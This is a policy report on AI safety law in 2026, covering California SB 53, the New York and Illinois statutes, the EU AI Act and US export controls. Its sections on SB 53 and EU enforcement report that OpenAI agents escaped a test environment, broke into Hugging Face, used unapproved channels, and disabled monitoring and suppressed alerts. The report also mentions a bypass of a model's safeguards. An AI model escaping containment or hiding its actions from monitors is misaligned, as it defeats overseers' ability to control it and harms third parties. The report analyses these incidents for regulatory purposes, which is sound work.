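In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that telling the government about security incidents was a national security duty and not optional. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reported that the statement specified no penalties. Without legal power behind it, such a demand depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the administration.

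Other proposals would create firmer duties. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced on September 29, that would use military contracts instead of the DPA. AI suppliers with Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million would report on the security of their models, update the information every 90 days and disclose acute national security risks within 72 hours. The Pentagon would have 180 days after enactment to write the regulations, twice as long as Commerce had in 2023. A developer could avoid these duties by not taking large military contracts. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Biden's order did not single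 out this use, which matters more now that AI does much of the research.

The DPA would still be the quickest route if a president wanted the reports back, but Congress has to keep renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that never expire, and the reporting power isn't among them. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, so even an order that had survived the change of president would have lost its legal basis for several weeks. Congress then extended the Act to September 30, 2026, and has presumably done so again, because CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported a new use of it that October. BIS still runs industrial surveys, and in November 2026 it announced one of about 500 manufacturing organizations (Newsroom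 America, 2026). A new president could probably reuse the text of section 4.2 and have BIS send AI developers a mandatory survey within three months.

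## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) revived mandatory reporting after Biden's order ended, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. A stronger California bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024, which explains much of what SB 53 leaves out.

### From veto to law

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Their developers would have needed outside safety audits and a way to shut a model down in an emergency. They would also have faced clearer legal liability for harm, but only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Stein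 and Harris, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, 2025).

Several of the largest AI developers fought the bill. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting but warned that the bill might hold back innovation at large companies. He set up a working group of experts to study the question.

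Stein and Harris compared this to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They were right to expect no progress on liability, since SB 53 gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue its developer. But California passed this weaker law quickly. Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025. In June the working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

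SB 53's duties began 359 days after the bill was introduced and 94 days after it was signed. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took about 23 months to impose any duty on these companies, which is probably the fairer measure. California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after signature, so the veto of SB 1047 delayed such duties by about a year. In the coverage formula, a year's delay lowers a law's coverage by 39% if the danger takes two years to arrive on average, and by 10% if it takes ten.

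Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which mattered a great deal in 2026.

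### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure used in Biden's order. Computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the total, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

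Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. It must explain how the company tests for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must then follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law sets no minimum for what a company must promise in its framework, so a company can comply by promising little. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

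The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

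Large developers must send California's disaster agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials could therefore learn about models that have not been released. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying OES in writing.

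All frontier developers, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OES must run the reporting channel and review the companies' reports. It may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model or order a change. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymized totals.

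SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. This protection may matter more than the incident reports, because an employee can report a danger before anything has gone wrong.

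Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, three months before California finished work on SB 53. That version would have prohibited companies from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The law that New York enacted late that year is much closer to California's. Its main duties begin on January 1, 2027, more than 18 months after the vote. Because the legislature's term began in January 2025, the time from the bill's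 introduction to the start of those duties is at most about two years.

Illinois's SB 315 drew nearly unanimous support, Fortune (2026) reported, and the governor signed it in July 2026. It requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, at least 17 months after the signing. Advocates had sought audits in the two earlier laws without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If someone in mid-November 2026 expects danger in two years on average, they should see a 43% chance that it comes before 2028. With a ten-year average, the chance is 11%.

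| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Audits from 2028 |
| Lag | 359 days from introduction | 18 to 24 months from introduction | At least 17 months from signature to first audit |
| Definitions | Models above 10^26 operations; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Nearly identical | Nearly identical |
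| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Annual |
| Anonymous channel for employees | Required | Not required | Required |
| Local rules on frontier models | Prohibited | Not addressed | Prohibited |

The main new duty in the Illinois law is audits. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these requirements as going beyond California's.

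OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard built by the states, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The consultancy KPMG (2026) also thinks the laws could become a national standard in practice. If so, the New York and Illinois laws change less than California's did, because a company that already complies with California's has little left to do. They would still keep the duties in force if California repealed its law, although federal pre-emption could override all three at once.

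### The 2026 break-ins under SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. If it was a critical safety incident under SB 53, the company had to report it to the state by August 5 at the latest.

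CalMatters describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The statute has four categories:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.

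CalMatters leaves out deception, the only category that can apply when nobody has been harmed. The Hugging Face break-in almost certainly falls outside the other categories, because nobody is known to have been hurt and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

It is harder to say whether the break-in counts as deception. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that such agents can "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels", which sounds like subverting controls. An autonomous attack on another company is also fair evidence of increased catastrophic risk, since the law's definition of that risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because a test of hacking skill isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer.

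It is unclear whether the agents' behavior was "deceptive", and a company's lawyers could reasonably argue either way. An agent that escapes through an unknown software flaw has bypassed a control without necessarily misleading anyone. The agents also used stolen credentials, but if they used them to get into Hugging Face, they deceived Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If they did so in this attack, OpenAI probably had to report it.

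A later case fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hiding alerts from the people meant to see them is close to the ordinary meaning of deception, and everyday internal use is not an evaluation. It is still unclear whether the behavior demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase that SB 53 doesn't define.

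No public record shows whether OpenAI filed a report on either incident. The developer first decides whether an event qualifies, and any report it files is confidential. A company that reads the definition narrowly can therefore choose not to report an event, and the public has no way to tell. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a missing report, but only after learning of the incident some other way. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, so they may well have the same problem. In September Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to more losses of control.

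### Results of the first year

By the end of December, SB 53 will have been in force longer than Biden's reporting duty was, yet there is little public evidence of what it has achieved. There is no official count of safety frameworks, because companies publish them on their own websites and don't file them with the state. A count would be weak evidence of the law's effect anyway, since the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, though it also found that not all developers were reporting consistently enough. The number of incident reports will remain unknown at least until OES produces its first totals in 2027.

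California is not known to have penalized anyone under SB 53. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but the claims described in news reports rest on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. He also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He may have turned to broader laws partly because SB 53 provides only for civil penalties against developers, and partly because its definition of an incident is uncertain.

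The lawsuit also suggests that the state knew little about OpenAI's incidents. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. Bonta complained that the company withheld detailed information about dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

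OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and worked constructively with the attorney general, and that every major AI lab has found the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations. But if the state is even roughly right, its investigators had to demand basic facts about losses of control more than eight months after a transparency law took effect, and they still don't have them.

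Officials may need more time and staff. In late 2025 Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law. By September Bonta was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, as he said at a conference run by TheWrap, according to its article *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

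*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment published on November 10, is the most detailed guidance on carrying out the law. It still treats basic matters as California's to decide, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. California still needs this advice in the law's eleventh month, which shows that a law can take effect well before the system for carrying it out is working. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since joined OES, where he may be able to help build that system.

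### Voluntary audits

SB 53 lets the state read a company's claims but doesn't provide anyone to check them. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of independent assessors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor, according to CalMatters, although CBS News' headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise.

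Companies can already invite outside evaluators, as Anthropic did with METR. Audits under the new state framework are unlikely before 2027, because California laws normally don't take effect until January, and the state then has to write standards and approve the first organizations. Newsom has told agencies to speed this up, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but that doesn't require anyone to use the system.

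California would need another law to require audits. If legislators introduced a bill when they return on December 7, 2026, and it moved as fast as SB 53, it would take effect around January 2028, no sooner than Illinois's audits begin. Preparing the standards and the registry now would still help, because required audits could not start without qualified auditors. If two-thirds of each house passed the bill as an urgency measure, it could take effect immediately, and the start date for audits would then depend on the state's preparations.

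The reliability of an audit also depends on the auditor's independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, because they want to be invited back. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Newsom's advisers have suggested letting the state, rather than companies, assign auditors. A registry with independence standards would help somewhat, but the pressure would remain as long as companies choose their own auditors.

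### Whether transparency reduces risk

Critics who want stronger rules argue that laws like SB 53 mostly require what companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest bills mirroring industry practice had become law, while the most demanding had failed. If companies would have published similar frameworks anyway, the law has little effect, however long it stays in force.

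Enforcement is a second weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. That prediction appears correct so far. Bonta's investigation concerned an attack that had been public for weeks, and no SB 53 report is known to have prompted it.

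The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that SB 53 would make developers spend heavily on "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Since the summer of 2026, it has been harder to call losses of control hypothetical. If most large developers already had frameworks, writing one can't have been a great burden on them.

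Supporters reply that legislators need evidence before they can write good rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while acting too late leaves people exposed. Under a "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and governments check it. Brookings, another think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence base for later regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

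Bailey also argues that these laws hold developers to their safety commitments. This is probably the best argument that SB 53 has a direct effect. Since the start of 2026, a company that ignores its own framework risks a penalty, where before it risked only embarrassment. That risk could influence companies even if none ever pays a penalty, although a company can still rewrite its framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

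The argument about evidence is weaker if dangerous AI arrives soon. OES will start producing annual totals in 2027. A bill that drew on them and moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in about January 2028, almost four years after Wiener introduced SB 1047. A forecast that puts superhuman AI researchers in 2027 implies that the stronger rules would come after the systems they were written for. Someone who expects danger in the 2030s has time to wait for the evidence, and would probably get better rules by doing so.

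The evidence that changed California's position in 2026 came mostly from company announcements and outside investigations, which made the break-ins public. Within two months, Newsom was asking for audits and shutdown powers much like those he had vetoed in SB 1047. But SB 1047 had already failed, so it may be fairer to compare SB 53 with having no law. SB 53 gave California a reporting channel and an agency that legislators can now strengthen by amendment. If the first OES report shows few or no incidents for a year in which one company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, the legislature will have good reason to rewrite the definition of an incident.

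## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to rules that officials could enforce against developers of the most capable models. It gives those officials stronger powers than Biden's order or SB 53 did, including the power to take a model off the market.

### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The proposal mainly regulated particular uses of AI, with strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and put no duties on general-purpose models as such. In December 2022, member-state governments added general-purpose systems to their negotiating position but left most of the details for later. The European Parliament drafted the first full set of duties on the models themselves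 in June 2023.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 14, 2023 | Parliament adopts its draft, with duties on models | 26 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on the main terms | 32 |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 51 |
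| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |

The EU therefore took 51 months from its 2021 proposal to impose the first duties on models and 63 months to make them enforceable. Counting from Parliament's draft, it took about 26 and 38 months. Parliament's draft is the fairer starting point for measuring how quickly the EU can regulate frontier models, because the 2021 proposal contained no rules for them. By that measure, the EU imposed its first duties almost as fast as California, which took about 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047, but no one could enforce the EU's duties for another year.

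If danger takes two years to arrive on average, there is a 21% chance that it takes more than 38 months and a 7% chance that it takes more than 63. If it takes ten years on average, the chances are 73% and 59%.

### Duties on models with systemic risk

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, gives the legal definition: a risk that is specific to the capabilities of powerful general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights that can spread at scale.

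The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order and SB 53. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one, so officials can learn about a model before its release. They then have four duties under Article 55, most of which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
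- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

### The Code of Practice

A company cannot tell from Article 55 alone how much testing is enough or how soon it must report an incident. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice to answer such questions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, and the experts wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late and 23 days before the duties began.

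Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commit to writing a safety framework. It must define tiers of risk, specify the safeguards needed at each tier, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. That estimate could be unusually useful on short timelines, since it would give officials time to prepare for a dangerous capability.

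Signatories must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before releasing it. They run lighter tests throughout development and a full risk assessment before release. Before putting the model on the market, they must also send the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

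The Code gives providers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) puts the longest deadline at 15 days, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A cybersecurity breach can qualify even if nobody is hurt, so the Code avoids the main gap in SB 53's definition.

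The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the list either. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, but they must show they comply in another way.

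### What developers did before enforcement

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties were legally binding, but the Commission could not fine developers or compel them to provide information. That year is a rough test of whether a law changes conduct before anyone can enforce it.

The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers signed the Code and were implementing it, and that the AI Office held technical talks with them about improving how they assess and reduce risks. But the Commission has an interest in showing that its law works, and it has not published a list of what the companies changed.

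Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company changed its practices, because the leading developers already had safety frameworks. xAI agreed to the safety chapter while calling other parts of the Act and Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation," according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its partial signature suggests that companies accepted the commitments they minded least.

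The Act more plausibly affected the reporting of the 2026 break-ins. Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the incidents before they became public. The reporting duty had been in force for almost a year by then. The companies might have briefed the Commission anyway, and the advance warning was probably short, since both soon disclosed the incidents publicly.

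The Commission still depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. By May 2026 OpenAI had offered it access to a model, while Anthropic was in talks but had not yet done so, according to the US broadcaster KFGO. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic later offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

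The clearest evidence of noncompliance concerns a simpler duty, publishing a summary of a model's training content. By late August 2026, more than 30 AI companies had neither done so nor joined the AI Office's informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may not have been obliged to publish yet, since companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. Publishing a summary can also invite copyright lawsuits. Even so, without enforcement, the duty seems to have been followed mainly by companies that already wanted a good relationship with the regulator. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or redesigned a model because of the Act.

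The Commission was not fully prepared either. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists until its own powers began. It appointed the panel only two months before then, on June 1, 2026. The procedural rules for evaluating models and imposing fines entered into force on August 10, eight days after the powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

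### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

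The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other set to the companies with missing training summaries. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

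The developers answered, but the Commission still lacked basic facts about the break-ins. On November 6 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

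Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists why the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic a second time. She acknowledged that companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty cannot solve that problem unless it comes with a duty to monitor the agents.

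As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have fined a model developer under the Act or ordered one to change, restrict or withdraw a model. News reports have described its questions as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen spoke of formal investigations as a possible next step. An open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary. It also warned that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to verify.

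Four months is a short time to build a case that would survive in court, and the AI Office is small. A Commission official counted 145 staff, including 38 on the safety team and 34 on the compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people on the safety team alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Enforcement may also strain relations with the United States. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

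A legal dispute could limit the Act's use in the very cases that prompted the questions, the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests. Lawyers argue that the research exemption exempts testing from the Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If they are right, the Act is weakest against a system that escapes control before release. The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development. The Code's safety chapter also covers the period before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law, so a court may eventually have to decide.

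### The Omnibus delay

The EU has already postponed another part of the Act. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In September 2025, Virkkunen opposed delaying the Act but stressed that technical standards had to be ready, as MLex reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later, the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package.

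The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, it postponed them by a year, to August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

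The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so it probably had little direct effect on catastrophic risk. But it shows that legislators can postpone duties that have not yet begun, even after the law has entered into force. If the EU had delayed the model rules by 16 months instead, their coverage would have fallen by about half if the mean arrival time is two years, and by 12% if it is ten years. The Code may have helped protect the model rules from delay, because it gave companies a way to comply with them while the standards for high-risk systems were still missing.

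The same amendment, the Omnibus, also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, a little over four months after the amendment entered into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Whether the slowness was worth it

In Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, Virkkunen defends the Act as a "durable framework" that offers companies legal certainty. A single regulation binds developers in all 27 member states, so a company cannot avoid it by moving from France to Ireland. Repealing it would require the full EU legislative procedure. *EU AI Code Safety*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, suggests that the Code's safety chapter could shape what the rest of the world expects of frontier developers.

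Consultation probably helped too. Fewer developers might have signed the Code if they had played no part in writing it, and the long negotiation left time to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered. The timing was largely luck, though, and the EU could have passed a narrower law sooner and amended it after ChatGPT came out.

The Omnibus weakened the claim that the rules provide legal certainty, because it moved the high-risk deadline in the final week, after companies had prepared for the original date. Slow lawmaking also leaves technical details out of date. The Code's drafters assumed that the strictest duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The Commission can update the threshold, and may need to so that its small safety team can concentrate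 on the most dangerous models.

The year between the duties taking effect and the Commission gaining the power to enforce them is the hardest delay to defend. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only weeks before that year ended. If danger takes an average of two years to arise, counting from Parliament's draft, the chance of enforcement starting first would have been 34% instead of 21% had it begun with the duties in August 2025. That date would have been unreasonable, because companies would have had only three weeks to study the final Code. A six-month gap would have given them time to adapt and let the Commission demand information and test models from February 2026.

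## Export controls on chips and on AI models

US export controls, which restrict what people may send or disclose to foreigners, can take effect far faster than the EU's AI Act did. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, and the company switched both off for every customer that night. Since 2022 the department has used the same powers to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips, and it has tightened, dropped and loosened those limits several times.

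### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian goods, software and technology whose export could threaten national security. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules. Exporters may need a license to ship a controlled item, and foreign buyers may need one to transfer it to someone else. Officials can grant or refuse each application, so they can loosen a control by granting more licenses, without rewriting the rule.

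Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A company that shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California may need the same license it would need to email the designs to Shanghai. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

BIS has two ways to act without asking for comments first. It can issue an interim final rule, which binds everyone on publication and collects comments afterwards. Biden's quarterly reporting rule instead went out for comment first and was never finalized. BIS can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.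 The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they don't have to review these letters, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026).

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

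| Date | Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Early in the day | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw its latest model |
| June 12 | 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12 | 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter |
| June 12 | By 10:29 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| June 26 | | Commerce lets listed partners use Mythos 5 |
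| June 30 | | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described the 1:00 p.m. call. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the letter arrived. The last entry for that day is the time on an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The shutdown came at most about five hours after the letter.

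Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and they believed this workaround exposed dangerous hacking capabilities. Lutnick's letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

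Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and revealed nothing that other public models couldn't find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

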